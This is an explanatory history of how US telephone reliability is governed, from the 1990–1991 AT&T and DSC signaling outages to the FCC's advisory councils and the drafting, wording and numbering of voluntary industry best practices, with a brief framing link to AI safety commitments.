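# Voluntary best practices and binding rules in telecom reliability, from the 1990 outages to AI safety commitments

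## How telephone reliability is governed in the United States

Private companies own and run almost all of the American telephone network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate communications, oversees them, but since 1992 it has relied more on advice than on law to keep the network working. A series of advisory councils, with members mostly from the industry, has written about a thousand recommendations, which the industry calls best practices, for telephone companies and their suppliers. The FCC urges companies to follow them but has made only a few compulsory. The record of this arrangement now also interests people outside telephony, because AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments since 2023 and governments have to decide which of those, if any, to write into law.

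### Carriers, switches and signaling

A carrier is a company that transmits calls or data for the public in return for payment. Local carriers serve homes and offices, and long-distance carriers link the local networks. A switch is a machine that connects one line to another. *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, describes the route of an ordinary long-distance call. The call travels from the telephone over a loop cable to an end-office switch, also called the local exchange. A trunk cable then carries it to a tandem switch, which joins other switches together, and from there it goes to a switch of the long-distance carrier. At the far end, it passes through the same kinds of equipment in reverse order.

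A separate computer network, the signaling network, checks whether a call can get through and sets up its path before any speech travels. The main system for this is Signaling System 7 (SS7). A signaling fault can stop calls across a region even when all its cables are intact. Of the 1,006 outages that carriers reported to GAO for 1990 and 1991, only 14 involved a signaling facility, but those 14 affected 9.6 million of the 69.3 million customers who lost service.

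Until 1984, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, owned most of the country's telephone network. Bell Labs designed the equipment, Western Electric built it, and the local operating companies installed and maintained it following a shared set of written instructions, the Bell System Practices. Reliability was largely an internal matter. If AT&T's engineers wanted every local company to test a switch in a certain way, they could write that into the instructions.

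On January 1, 1984, under a court-approved plan that settled a federal antitrust suit, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. When GAO later ran its survey, it had to question 15 holding companies to cover 93 percent of local lines and three long-distance companies to cover 89 percent of that market. These firms had separate owners and budgets, and none could give orders to the others, but they still had to pass calls between their networks.

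Failures were also growing larger. In 1980 the major local companies used computers to switch calls in 26 percent of their switching offices, and GAO expected the share to reach 94 percent by 1994. Local carriers' fiber optic cable grew from half a million miles in 1986 to more than 3 million at the end of 1990. Traffic was moving through fewer cables and switches, so a single break cut off more people. Before 1990 the FCC had played what GAO called "a very limited role" in reliability, but a run of large outages in 1990 and 1991 led it to take a larger one.

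### How the FCC makes a rule

The FCC can make binding rules only where Congress has given it the authority. In its guidance for the public, the agency gives the example of a rule requiring lights on broadcast towers so that aircraft can avoid them. Before it starts writing a rule, the FCC considers whether it could fix the problem without one, or with a lighter one, such as a requirement to disclose information.

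If the FCC decides to go ahead, it normally follows the notice-and-comment procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act. It publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, which contains the text of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Anyone may then file comments, usually for at least 30 days, and reply to the comments of others. After reading the comments, the FCC adopts, changes or drops the rule. It often issues a final rule in a Report and Order, where it must explain its reasons and respond to significant objections. If the final text is not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning a change that the public could have foreseen, the FCC must ask for comments again. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication.

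A carrier that objects to a rule can petition the FCC to reconsider it, and can challenge it in a federal court of appeals with or without petitioning first. According to the FCC's lawyers, the usual grounds for a challenge include that the agency skipped a required step or exceeded the authority Congress delegated to it. A carrier in unusual circumstances can also ask for a waiver.

Unlike FCC rules, an advisory committee's recommendations bind nobody, so a carrier that dislikes one can decline to follow it without going to court. The Federal Advisory Committee Act lets an agency set up a group of outsiders to advise it if the group keeps minutes and working papers and opens them to the public, according to the FCC's *Summary of the Federal Advisory Committee Act and Implementing Regulations*. The group also needs a charter. The FCC's *Charter of the Network Reliability and Interoperability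 Council*, which ran to January 2004, limited the council to gathering data and preparing studies, reports and recommendations. The FCC budgeted $200,000 a year for the council and three staff-years of its own labor, compared with 12 from companies and other governments. The FCC chooses the members, whereas anyone may comment on a proposed rule.

The history of outage reporting shows how the two processes work together. In February 1992 the FCC adopted a rule requiring telephone companies to report any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or more. The council tried out a threshold of 30,000 customers for six months and in December recommended that the FCC adopt it. The recommendation changed no company's legal duties until the FCC itself adopted the lower threshold, which Albers, of the local carrier Bell Atlantic, describes as part of the later reporting requirements.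 When the FCC announced changes to the reporting rules in 1994, it credited the council with recommending most of them.

### Best practice, standard and mandate

The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), a standards body with telecom companies as members, keeps the current list of best practices. The list has 1,098 numbered practices, each using the word "should". One urges operators to set up direct contact between their network control centers for maintenance, upgrades and outages. According to ATIS's *NRSC Best Practice Tutorial*, a practice is included only if it has worked in actual use, expresses a single idea, addresses a class of problems rather than one incident, and has the agreement of experts.

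A technical standard is more exact than a best practice. It specifies a design or procedure in enough detail for an outsider to check whether a product or company conforms. Companies adopt standards largely because their equipment has to work with other companies' equipment. The FCC (2000) distinguished between the two when it told its council to report on how much carriers were using best practices and how much they were using the standards of Committee T1, a telecommunications standards committee. A mandate is a binding rule, and a company that breaks it can be penalized.

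The same precaution can take any of these forms. The wording in this table is invented for illustration.

| Form | Wording | If a carrier ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Carriers should test new software before installing it in a live switch. | No legal consequence. |
| Technical standard | A conforming test shall run the new release on a separate switch for 24 hours at full load. The release passes if the switch completes 99.99 percent of calls. | The carrier cannot claim to conform, and may breach a contract that calls for the standard. |
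| Mandate | Each carrier shall test every new release under the standard before installing it, and shall keep the results for two years. | The FCC can investigate and fine the carrier. |

Both the standard and the mandate use the word "shall," but in a standard it binds only those who choose to conform.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners advise software makers that it is "critical" to run a deployment program with robust testing. A mobile network standard in iTecSpec's *Software Management* describes a process in which the operator requests a feature, the vendor delivers a release with its documentation and installation procedure, and a department of the operator reviews the software before approving it. The standard also allows the vendor to certify a whole series of releases instead if automation makes the operator's review unnecessary.

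The FCC's outage rule of the 1990s required carriers to report on voluntary best practices but did not require them to follow the practices. Within 30 days of an outage, the carrier had to file a final report giving the root cause. The report also had to list any best practices or industry standards that the council had identified to address that type of outage, and evaluate how well they had applied in that case.

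### The case for advice and the case for rules

People in the industry have argued since the first council that each company should choose which practices to follow, because networks differ in age, size and equipment, and a precaution that protects one may do nothing for another. The first council wrote that "Not every recommendation will be appropriate for every company in every circumstance", and ATIS still quotes the line. ATIS considers it impractical, if not impossible, to decide which practices should be mandatory for every company. It adds that mandatory practices would interfere with companies' pricing, and that old and new technologies can coexist only if compliance stays voluntary.

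Rules are also slower to change than a company's own test procedures, which it can revise without outside approval. Suppose the FCC had required the 24-hour test in the table, and vendors then moved to small weekly releases, which carriers install on a few switches at a time and withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Carriers would have to keep running the old test or apply for waivers until the FCC finished another round of proposal, comment and order.

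The case for rules starts from the fact that a carrier whose network goes down loses some revenue and goodwill, but much of the damage falls on other people. When an AT&T outage in New York in 1991 cut air traffic controllers off from radar sites and radio channels, airlines canceled or delayed 1,174 flights, affecting 85,000 passengers, according to FCC figures that GAO reported.

A carrier that counts only its own losses will pass up some safeguards that are worth their cost to society. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly chance of a major outage by *p*, and that an outage would cost the carrier *F* and everyone else *E*. The carrier buys the safeguard when *c* < *pF*, but society as a whole gains whenever *c* < *p*(*F* + *E*). The carrier therefore won't buy a safeguard whose cost lies between those two amounts, even though it is worth having. As a hypothetical example,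 suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and lowers the chance of an outage by two percentage points, and an outage would cost the carrier $20 million and others $80 million. The carrier declines the safeguard because it expects to save only $0.4 million a year, although the expected saving to everyone, including the carrier, is $2 million.

Competition can narrow this gap if customers can tell which carriers are reliable and are free to switch. It does less for customers of other carriers, whose calls fail in a network they didn't choose.

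Rauscher, who directed network reliability at Lucent's Bell Labs and chaired the council's group on physical security, accepted much of both arguments. Rauscher (2003), in *The Role of Best Practices in Protecting the Public Communications Infrastructure*, told a standards conference that experts within each company should decide which practices to implement. The talk also included a chart of a "security gap" between the security that the marketplace demands and the higher level that national security needs, with a note that closing it would take incentives and government support.

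The two arguments are compatible, because the first concerns who knows what to do and the second concerns who has reason to pay for it. An engineer can know exactly which test to run and still fail to get the budget. The dispute therefore depends a good deal on two factual questions, which are whether carriers adopt the practices when nobody makes them and, where they don't, whether the FCC could write a rule that would still make sense five years later.

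### The councils, 1992 to 2026

A council expires with its charter, normally after two years, so the FCC has repeatedly had to renew or recreate it.

- **1992.** The FCC filed the first charter of the Network Reliability Council (NRC) on January 6.
- **1994.** The FCC (1994) renewed it and added the effects of increasing interconnection and new technologies to its work.
- **1996.** After Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, the FCC (1996) renamed it the Network Reliability and Interoperability Council (NRIC) and asked it for advice on coordinated network planning. This was NRIC III, as the numbering carried on from the two NRCs.
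- **1998.** NRIC IV began on January 6, according to the FCC's *Renewing of Charter of the Network Reliability and Interoperability Council* (1998). Its theme was the year 2000 date change.
- **2000.** NRIC V took up the reliability of packet-switched networks, the kind that carry internet traffic.
- **2002.** NRIC VI turned to homeland security. Cable, wireless, satellite and internet companies joined for the first time, as the agency announced in the FCC's *Communications Industry Adopts Measures to Improve Emergency Preparedness of Nation's Telecommunications Service* (2002).
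- **2004.** NRIC VII, the last under that name, worked on emergency calls, security, wireless and data networks, and broadband. Its charter ran to December 29, 2005, under the FCC's *Network Reliability and Interoperability Council; Charter Renewal* (2004).
- **2007.** After more than a year without a council, the agency announced the Communications Security, Reliability and Interoperability Council (CSRIC) in the FCC's *Federal Advisory Committee Act; Communications Security, Reliability and Interoperability Council* (2007). It replaced both NRIC and a sister council for the broadcast media.
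- **2009 to 2019.** CSRIC II to CSRIC VI followed at two-year intervals; the FCC (2017) chartered the sixth.
- **2019.** CSRIC VII ran from March 15, 2019 to March 14, 2021, by the FCC's dates.
- **2021.** The FCC (2021) planned to start CSRIC VIII by the end of June, about three months after the previous charter had expired.
- **2024.** CSRIC IX followed in March, on the schedule that the FCC (2024) had announced, after a gap of about nine months.
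- **2026.** CSRIC X began on March 26, with a charter to March 25, 2028. The FCC (2026) gave it six tasks, among them the security of submarine cables and the common causes of "sunny day" outages, the kind that happen without a storm or other disaster.

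## 1990 to 1993: the signaling outages and the first council

The first of the outages that led to the council hit AT&T's long-distance network on Monday, January 15, 1990, the Martin Luther King holiday. It began with a minor hardware fault in one New York City switch, a 4ESS, the model used throughout the network. AT&T described what followed in a technical report, which Kemp (1990) posted to an online discussion group as *AT&T Crash Statement*.

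1. At about 2:30 p.m. the New York switch stopped taking new calls while it ran its recovery routine, which lasted four to six seconds. It sent messages asking the switches connected to it to hold their calls, and each of them marked it as out of service.
2. Once it had recovered, the New York switch began sending out calls again. When the first of these reached a neighboring switch, a processor there started updating its records to show that New York was back.
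3. A software flaw left that processor vulnerable for several seconds during the update. If two more call messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they corrupted some of its data, and it shut down to reset itself.
4. The processor had a duplicate, which took over. Another closely spaced pair of messages then knocked out the duplicate in the same way, and the whole switch lost its connection to the signaling network.
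5. When that switch recovered, it sent out its own backlog of calls, and these had the same effect on its neighbors.

AT&T had introduced the flaw in mid-December, when it loaded a software update into all 114 of its 4ESS switches, according to a trade-press report that Neumann (1990) circulated in *Cause of AT&T network failure*. The update was meant to let switches turn to a backup signaling network more quickly when the main one had trouble. AT&T said it had tested the software rigorously in the laboratory but could not have predicted this combination of events. Heavy traffic was not to blame, since fewer people were calling than on a normal Monday.

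Engineers first tried their standard procedures for restoring the signaling network, but these failed. They then suspended signaling on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the affected processors, and the network settled. They cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m., nine hours after the trouble began. A later account, *All Circuits are Busy Now*, puts the number of blocked calls at more than 50 million. GAO's survey of the period includes a 1990 software outage that affected 21.7 million customers, which is almost certainly this outage, although GAO doesn't name the carrier.

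### June and July 1991

Local networks failed in a similar way the next year. In these networks, signaling messages travel between switches through computers called signal transfer points. Chesapeake and Potomac, the Bell Atlantic subsidiary serving the Washington area, had four of them, and Pacific Bell had four in Los Angeles. DSC Communications, of Plano, Texas, made both systems.

On the morning of June 26, 1991, Chesapeake and Potomac was moving more traffic onto one of its four transfer points, the computers its switches needed to set up calls to one another, when the machine malfunctioned. It overwhelmed the other three with erroneous messages when it should have shut itself down and left the work to them, according to New York Times stories that Dispater (1991) reprinted in *Phrack World News*, a hackers' newsletter. In Los Angeles the same day, one transfer point sent out messages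 reporting a problem, and the other three froze under the load. A Pacific Bell spokesman attributed the timing to chance.

In July a DSC vice president, Frank Perpiglia, told a House subcommittee that the company had traced all the failures to recent software upgrades that it had not thoroughly tested. The telephone companies were running slightly different versions, and every version had the flaw. DSC and Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), the laboratory that the regional Bell companies owned jointly, later identified the exact error, as Deseret News reported in *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991). DSC had field-tested a major update in June and found a problem with how the update built a routing database. It sent out a patch to correct this, but a programmer had typed a 6 instead of a D in one 23-character line of the patch. About 200 engineers at DSC's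 headquarters searched for the cause. On July 4 they narrowed it down to 200 lines of code, which they had to read by eye, and found the error the next day.

The article gives these figures for the failures:

| Date in 1991 | Carrier and area | Customers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | Bell Atlantic: Washington, Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia | 5 million | 8 hours |
| June 26 | Pacific Bell: Los Angeles area | 3 million | 3 hours |
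| July 1 | Bell Atlantic: Pittsburgh | 1 million | 6 hours |
| July 1 | Pacific Bell: San Francisco | 2.4 million | 4 minutes |
| July 2 | Bell Atlantic: Pittsburgh | the same 1 million | 3 hours |

The FCC found that, besides the faulty code, the phone companies had failed to share information about earlier outages. Pacific Bell's Los Angeles network had failed on June 10, yet key operations staff at Bell Atlantic apparently knew nothing about it when their own network went down 16 days later. American carriers also hadn't heard about similar failures abroad. The FCC's report to Congress, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information*, concluded that the companies could have avoided or at least limited the outages by sharing what they knew.

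### New York, September 17, 1991

The third failure was caused by a loss of power, not by software. The Los Angeles Times gave AT&T's account in *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*. At 10 a.m. on a warm day when demand for electricity was high, AT&T moved a switching office in Lower Manhattan from the public supply to its own power. A faulty rectifier kept the diesel generators from starting, and the office fell back on a battery that could last about six hours. Alarms sounded and messages appeared, but the operators did not notice that they were running on the battery until 4:30 p.m., when it was nearly flat. It ran out before they could repair the system.

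This outage cut off air traffic controllers at Kennedy, La Guardia and Newark airports. Full telephone service took more than seven hours to return, according to GAO. FCC chairman Alfred Sikes was among the stranded passengers. AT&T later wrote to him that the failure came from staff not following existing procedures, rather than from "an inherent flaw in any system or resource", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*.

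### Identical software and a shared signaling network

Telephone engineers protected their networks mainly by duplicating equipment. If two processors fail independently, each with probability *q* in a given hour, the chance of losing both in that hour is *q*², or one in a million when *q* is one in a thousand. But the processors in AT&T's switches ran the same software and received the same calls, so whatever disabled the first was likely to disable the second, and the chance of losing both was much closer to *q*. The same was true of DSC's transfer points. In each case, every unit, including the spares, contained the same mistake.

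The signaling network then let failing machines disable healthy ones in 1990 and 1991, by carrying messages between them, some of which were quite ordinary. Without that network, a broken switch would have cut off only its own customers. An FCC investigator, quoted in a story that Dispater reprinted, worried that failures could spread further as companies linked their networks more closely, until "one system contaminates another".

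By GAO's count, software problems caused fewer outages than hardware problems in 1990 and 1991 but affected more than four times as many customers. The 273 hardware outages affected 8 million customers, or about 29,000 per outage, while the 198 software outages affected 37 million, or about 187,000 per outage. The January 1990 failure raised the software average a great deal, but even without it, the number of customers affected by software problems rose from 3.2 million in 1990 to 12.1 million in 1991. GAO's count of 9.6 million customers affected by faults in signaling facilities is also too low as a measure of the danger from signaling, because it can't include the 21.7 million affected in January 1990, which GAO must have counted under switches.

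The New York outage doesn't fit this pattern, because a power failure in one building caused it. The damage was so large because so much traffic, including the air traffic controllers' lines, passed through that building.

### Congress turns on the FCC

Two committees of the House of Representatives took up the outages. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations held hearings on July 10 and October 2, 1991, on the FCC's efforts to keep the telephone network reliable. *Asleep at the switch?* (1994) is the record of those hearings, and the committee used the same title for the report it issued in December 1991. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, chaired the other committee's subcommittee on telecommunications and finance. After the New York failure, he said that telephone companies could not relax their obligation to provide basic service, even with deregulation, and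 promised a bill.

Markey introduced the bill, H.R. 4789, on April 7, 1992. It would have required the FCC to "establish and enforce" reliability standards, according to *Telephone network reliability* (1992), the hearing record of the House Subcommittee on Telecommunications and Finance. It would also have made companies pay fines and refund customers after major outages caused by negligence. Sikes and the other four commissioners appeared at the hearing that day, and the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fines Urged for Negligent Phone Outages* (1992) that members of the FCC backed the bill. The bill did not become law.

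In September 1991, eight days after the New York failure, the Federal Register published the FCC's proposal for compulsory outage reports, *Amendment of Part 63 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Notification* (1991). In December the FCC decided to set up the Network Reliability Council, and it filed the council's charter in January 1992. The council had more than 30 members, including the chief executives of most of the large telephone companies and representatives of equipment makers, consumers, corporate and federal users, and state regulators.

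### Why the FCC chose a council

Officials and witnesses gave several reasons at the time for not imposing engineering rules, including a legal one. James Spurlock, an official in the FCC's common carrier division, told the Los Angeles Times after the New York failure that any requirement for cooperation beyond the planned notices would have to come from Congress. Markey's office agreed that the FCC needed new powers and said the bill would supply them.

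The FCC also saw no general decline to correct. Its report on the summer's failures found "virtually no evidence" of an adverse change in the reliability of the telephone system. Bellcore's data later gave this view some support. Fagerstrom and Healy (1993), in *The reliability of LEC telephone networks*, estimated that a local switch was available at least 99.9981 percent of the time, or down for at most about ten minutes a year. But an average like that is a poor measure of the failures that had alarmed Congress. Five million Bell Atlantic customers had lost service for eight hours in a single day, and the aim was to prevent rare events of that size.

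Another reason was that the FCC had only limited information on outages before it required reports. Congress had to ask GAO to find out how many there had been. When the FCC adopted the reporting rule in February 1992, it said the reports would help it decide how to deal with outages in the long term, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1992).

The failures did not point to an obvious rule either. *Network Reliability and Regulatory Oversight* (Noam 1991) quotes FCC staff's finding that most reliability problems were "inadvertent side effects of efforts to upgrade network capabilities". A rule requiring carriers to test new software might have caught DSC's patch. It probably would not have prevented the AT&T failure, because AT&T's tests of its update had missed the flaw. In the New York outage, workers did not follow a procedure that already existed.

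Noam, a Columbia University economist and former New York utility commissioner, argued against "micro-managing" companies' reliability investments at the October 1991 hearing of the Government Operations subcommittee. But Noam did not think competition would solve the problem, because customers can't judge a network's reliability before they buy, and a carrier has little reason to keep its own link better than the weakest one when a call crosses several networks. Noam wanted the FCC to bring carriers together to plan for emergencies, and to make them disclose their performance and warn one another of faults, as airlines report aircraft problems to the aviation regulator.

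Noam also wanted the prices a telephone company could charge to depend on its reliability. The FCC capped the prices of large telephone companies under a formula that accounted for inflation and productivity, and Noam proposed adding a reliability index to it. The regulator would choose the measures, weight them according to surveys of users, and let a company charge more or less depending on its score. The company would decide how to reach a good score. The FCC's measures of 1991 and 1992 consisted of collecting information and convening meetings. Noam said such steps were welcome but needed economic incentives to go with them.

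### Compulsory reports

The reporting rule took effect on April 6, 1992, with an initial threshold of 50,000 customers. Telephone companies had to notify the FCC within 90 minutes of the start of any outage that met the threshold and file a full written report later. The rule did not cover cellular or satellite systems, and the FCC did not propose including them until 2004.

The reporting threshold excluded most outages but covered most of the affected customers. GAO calculated that if the rule had been in force in 1990 and 1991, companies would have reported 121 of the 1,006 outages in its survey, and those 121 affected 47.6 million of the 69.3 million customers. Lowering the threshold to 30,000 customers, as the council wanted, would have added only 6.1 million affected customers, but the 161 additional outages would have more than doubled the number of cases to study.

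Companies reported 54 outages in the first six months, compared with 43 in the same months of 1991 and 24 in 1990. The earlier figures come from GAO's questionnaire, which companies answered later from their own records, so some of the increase may reflect better reporting.

### The threat to mandate mutual aid

On October 9, 1992, a flood in a Sprint switching station disrupted service to 1.6 million people in the Southeast. Rival long-distance companies offered to help but objected to any formal agreement to do so, according to a report by FCC staff. Some carriers thought such agreements were inconsistent with a competitive market.

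At the council's meeting that December, Sikes urged the members to consider a "mutual aid and restoration" pact and produce "concrete results". Outside the meeting, he said the FCC might mandate a formal arrangement if the industry did not act on its own. The arrangement would protect the lines serving 911 centers, airports, nuclear plants and military sites, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Mutual Aid Pact Urged for Phone Providers*. His threat is hard to reconcile with Spurlock's statement a year earlier that such requirements had to come from Congress, and carriers may have doubted that the FCC could carry it out.

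The threat had at most a partial effect. In a 1995 survey by the second council's Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team (1996), most companies that replied had mutual aid agreements. But the team counted informal agreements along with formal ones, and it had no figures from before the threat to compare with. NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee, found in its *Report on the Likelihood of a Widespread Telecommunications Outage* (1997) that the industry's plans for a widespread outage were still "company oriented." It asked the president to have federal agencies work with carriers on better coordination. Five years after Sikes spoke, the industry evidently had no formal national arrangement of the kind the FCC had threatened to impose.

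### The 1993 report and the steering committee

The council issued its findings on June 10, 1993, as *Network Reliability: A Report to the Nation*, a collection of technical papers with recommendations for carriers, manufacturers and the FCC. These recommendations were the first of the best practices. The council also recommended a permanent body to monitor reliability, and the industry formed the Network Reliability Steering Committee (NRSC), sponsored by ATIS.

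The NRSC analyzed the outages that companies reported to the FCC and published the trends in weekly, quarterly and annual reports. The Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team thought its most useful service was probably simply passing each carrier's outage report to the others almost as soon as the carrier filed it. The reports included the root cause and the equipment involved, so a company could check whether it had the same switch or software, a warning Bell Atlantic did not have in June 1991.

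Carriers shared this information because the law required them to file it. In its 2004 proposal to extend reporting to other networks, *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications*, the FCC noted that companies had used the reports to confirm some best practices, discard others and write new ones. It thought this would probably not have worked as well, or at all, if reporting had been voluntary or the reports secret. It had some evidence from a trial, begun in 1999, in which it asked companies outside the rule to report outages voluntarily. Fewer than three dozen enrolled, few took an active part throughout, and even after participation improved, most reports left important fields blank.

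## 1992 to 2011: how the best practices were written and catalogued

The first council's recommendations of 1993 appeared in a set of technical papers. Later councils turned such recommendations into numbered entries in a single list, which they revised from term to term. For example, the wording of entry 566, on the circuits that carry emergency calls, changed over time.

When someone dials 911, the caller's local switch passes the call to a switch called the 911 tandem, which sends it to the right emergency call center. If a carrier runs all the circuits between two of these points along one route, a single cable cut can leave an area without 911. NRIC's *Homeland Security Public Safety (Focus Group 1C) Final Report* (2003) reprints the then-current remedy, which was to put half the circuits on one route and half on another, well away from it. The entry's suggested designs include a standby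 route that takes over automatically and a fiber ring, on which traffic can travel in either direction to avoid a cut. A carrier can also divide the circuits with digital cross-connects, machines that move circuits between routes, as a focus group of the old NRC had suggested.

### From a root cause to a numbered entry

Some practices started with the outage reports. The NRSC, the industry committee that analyzed them, sorted cable cuts by root cause. Its charts, which Rauscher showed in 2003, had separate categories for digging without notice, careless digging, cables marked in the wrong place and unmarked cables. When the committee saw a worrying trend, it appointed a team to study it and draft recommendations or best practices. It had teams on wireless, wireline and 911 outages in 2008 and 2009, according to ATIS's *Network Reliability Steering Committee 2008-2009 Biennial Report* (2010).

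The councils drafted most of the entries, through focus groups of volunteer experts, mainly from carriers and equipment suppliers. Rauscher's talk sets out the method that the sixth council's physical security group used after the attacks of September 11, 2001:

1. **Vulnerabilities.** The group listed the weaknesses of each ingredient of a network: power, environment, hardware, software, the network's layout, the traffic it carries, people and policy. Hardware, for example, is vulnerable to vibration, extreme temperatures and electromagnetic radiation.
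2. **Threats.** It listed what might exploit those weaknesses, from the hijacking of a network to nuclear war.
3. **Existing practices.** It collected the precautions that companies already took.
4. **Matching.** It looked for practices that would keep a threat from exploiting a vulnerability, or limit the damage if one did.

In entry 566, the vulnerability is the single route. A second route helps against all the threats, including excavators, floods and bombs. A practice that removes a vulnerability can protect against threats that nobody thought to list.

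By October 2002 the sixth council had collected about 450 procedures from operators, according to *Network Council to Urge New Practices* (Carlson, 2002), an article in the trade magazine eWeek. Jeff Goldthorp, the FCC official responsible for the council, said the aim was to "have the cream rise to the top".

The public safety group also surveyed police, fire and other emergency agencies that depended on the networks. It compared the needs described in the 229 responses with the existing entries, kept or amended entries that already met a need, and drafted new ones where none did. Entry 3203 arose because call-blocking features kept emergency warnings from reaching the telephone customers who used them, and kept 911 centers from calling back those who had hung up. Verizon and Qwest had already found ways to override some of these features, so the group could propose a best practice.

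The group's wireless subcommittee accepted an idea as a best practice if at least one provider already had a process for dealing with the problem. It listed untried ideas, such as joint planning meetings between satellite and land-based control centers, separately as recommendations. In practice the standard was often higher. The FCC's *Improving 911 Reliability* (2013) notes that, because the councils work by consensus, their practices generally cover what providers say they already do consistently.

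Consensus also made it hard to remove an entry. Under entry 567, carriers should mark the equipment behind 911 circuits with red tags so that maintenance workers treat it with care. The public safety group first thought this would address complaints about technicians disconnecting critical circuits. Members then pointed out that carriers had put red tags on so much equipment that the tags no longer helped. The group still left the entry unchanged and separately recommended that each company review its tagging.

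Once a focus group had agreed on its text, the full council voted. The sixth council's 56 members met on December 6, 2002, to review about 300 security practices and had until December 20 to vote on recommending them to the industry (Mark, 2002, *FCC Panel Weighs Security Practices*). The council endorsed the practices and put them on its website (Route Fifty, 2003, *Telecom advisory council has 300 ways to secure networks*). Each company then decided for itself what to do with them.

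### What the wording lets an outsider check

ATIS's drafting guidelines call for each practice to be proven in use, agreed on by experts and confirmed by a broad set of stakeholders. Each entry should contain one idea, so that a company can accept or reject it as a whole. It should also address a class of problems, which keeps out advice that is too narrow. For example, advice about testing patches would have helped other companies, but advice about the mistyped character that brought down DSC's transfer points in 1991 would not. An entry should not endorse a commercial product, which matters when competing suppliers sit in the same group. Its wording should not imply that it suits every situation or that anyone has to follow it. Each entry takes the form "[who] should [what]".

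Many older entries broke these rules. Entry 576 of 2003 combined two ideas about radio phone-ins and similar events that set off a flood of calls. One was to move them away from the switch that handles 911, and the other was to schedule them for quiet hours. A carrier that had done only one could not answer yes or no when asked if it followed the practice.

The key sentence of entry 566 in 2003 was "The 911 circuits should be placed over multiple, diverse interoffice facilities." The word "should" makes the practice voluntary, but an auditor could still check compliance by using route maps to see whether all the 911 circuits run through the same cable. The sentence does not specify who should act, which matters when one company owns the cable and another provides the 911 service.

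The seventh council rewrote the entry in 2004 or 2005. The FCC (2012) quoted the new version after a series of major 911 outages. Its staff said carriers could have prevented most of them by following existing practices. Under the new version, companies that run networks or sell services on them "should consider placing and maintaining" their 911 circuits on separate routes between offices. Naming the companies that should act is an improvement, and so is the word "maintaining", since carriers rearrange circuits over time and can put them back on the same route without noticing. ATIS once set up ten pairs of circuits on separate routes and found a year later that only four pairs were still separate.

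But the new version also adds the word "consider". A carrier that briefly discusses a second route and rejects it as too expensive has followed the recommendation. An auditor can no longer check compliance from route maps and would need a record of the discussion, which would not show whether a cable cut could still disable 911.

Entry 532 is vague in a different way. It asks operators to check "periodically" that their circuits are still as separate as their own design requires, and then to take "appropriate measures as needed". An audit every ten years would count as periodic, and a company whose design called for a single route would pass. An outsider could check that an audit had taken place, but the text gives no basis for judging it too late or the repairs inadequate.

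Phrases such as "where feasible" change the question from whether a company took a precaution to whether it could have. Under entry 574, network management centers should use certain controls "where technically feasible" to restore 911 service quickly. Outside engineers can use evidence to dispute whether a control was technically feasible. The phrase "where practical" makes cost relevant, and the company knows its costs far better than any auditor. Entry 3209, on how cable television companies receive local broadcasts, begins with "Where practical" and then uses "shall", the usual word in a mandate, but that word does not make the entry more binding.

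Other entries are easy to check. Under entry 513, operators should keep a list of contacts at other companies who can be reached at any hour, and an auditor could ask for the list and call the numbers. Under entry 758, a provider that has restored 911 service should make several test calls, which would appear in its records. Under entry 575, carriers should keep identical databases of callers' locations at two separate sites.

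Passing such a check does not guarantee a reliable service. The FCC described a carrier with two separate location databases and two separate points where the information entered its network. But all the physical paths from those entry points shared a single point of failure, and its failure affected emergency centers across a large region. The carrier had apparently followed entry 575 but still lacked the separation that entry 566 is meant to provide.

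### Numbers, tags and priorities

The full number of the rewritten entry is 8-7-0566. ATIS's key to the numbering makes it possible to read some of its history:

| Part | What it records | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The latest council when the list was issued | The first CSRIC, counting on from the first NRC |
| 7 | The council that last edited the entry | NRIC VII, 2004 to 2005 |
| 0 | The subject | Network reliability and interoperability |
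| 566 | The entry's own number | Circuits for 911 calls |

A subject digit of 8 means cybersecurity, 5 means physical security, 3 means public safety, and 1 means disaster recovery and mutual aid. In 2003 the entry was numbered 6-5-566, so the sixth council had not changed the fifth council's text. The seventh council must therefore have added the word "consider".

Each entry also has tags for the networks and organizations it concerns. The network tags in the 2003 report are wireline, wireless, satellite, cable and internet. The organization tags are service provider, network operator, equipment supplier, government, commercial landlord and public safety provider. The sixth council added the last three. A network operator builds and runs a network, while a service provider sells services to customers and may use another company's network. Entry 566 had tags for wireline networks and for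 service providers, network operators and public safety providers. Users can search the public database, the FCC's *CSRIC Best Practices*, by tag, keyword, entry number or priority level.

The priority levels came from a working group of the second CSRIC, which reported in January 2011. ATIS lists several standards for each level, and an entry needs to meet only one of them:

- **Critical** entries include those that significantly reduce the chance of a catastrophic failure, shorten serious outages or stop a failure from spreading to other areas. An entry also qualifies if it affects critical networks such as SS7 in every configuration, whatever their size.
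- **Highly important** entries include those that make emergency calls more likely to get through or help operators detect trouble. This level also takes in practices that have improved reliability but may not suit every company.
- **Important** entries promote sound maintenance and reliable equipment, or are common sense that companies generally follow anyway.

The levels rank entries by importance, not by whether anyone could verify that a company follows them. An entry can therefore be rated critical even if a company need only "consider" something to follow it.

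### How the catalogue grew

In October 2003 Rauscher said the catalogue had about 750 entries. About 250 covered network reliability and interoperability, 250 physical security, 150 cybersecurity, 50 business continuity and 50 public safety.

Most of these practices seem to have been recent. In March of that year, NRIC (2003) listed 478 practices that the sixth council had submitted for adoption. If all of them were new, the catalogue had only about 270 entries when the council turned to homeland security, and it more than doubled in less than two years.

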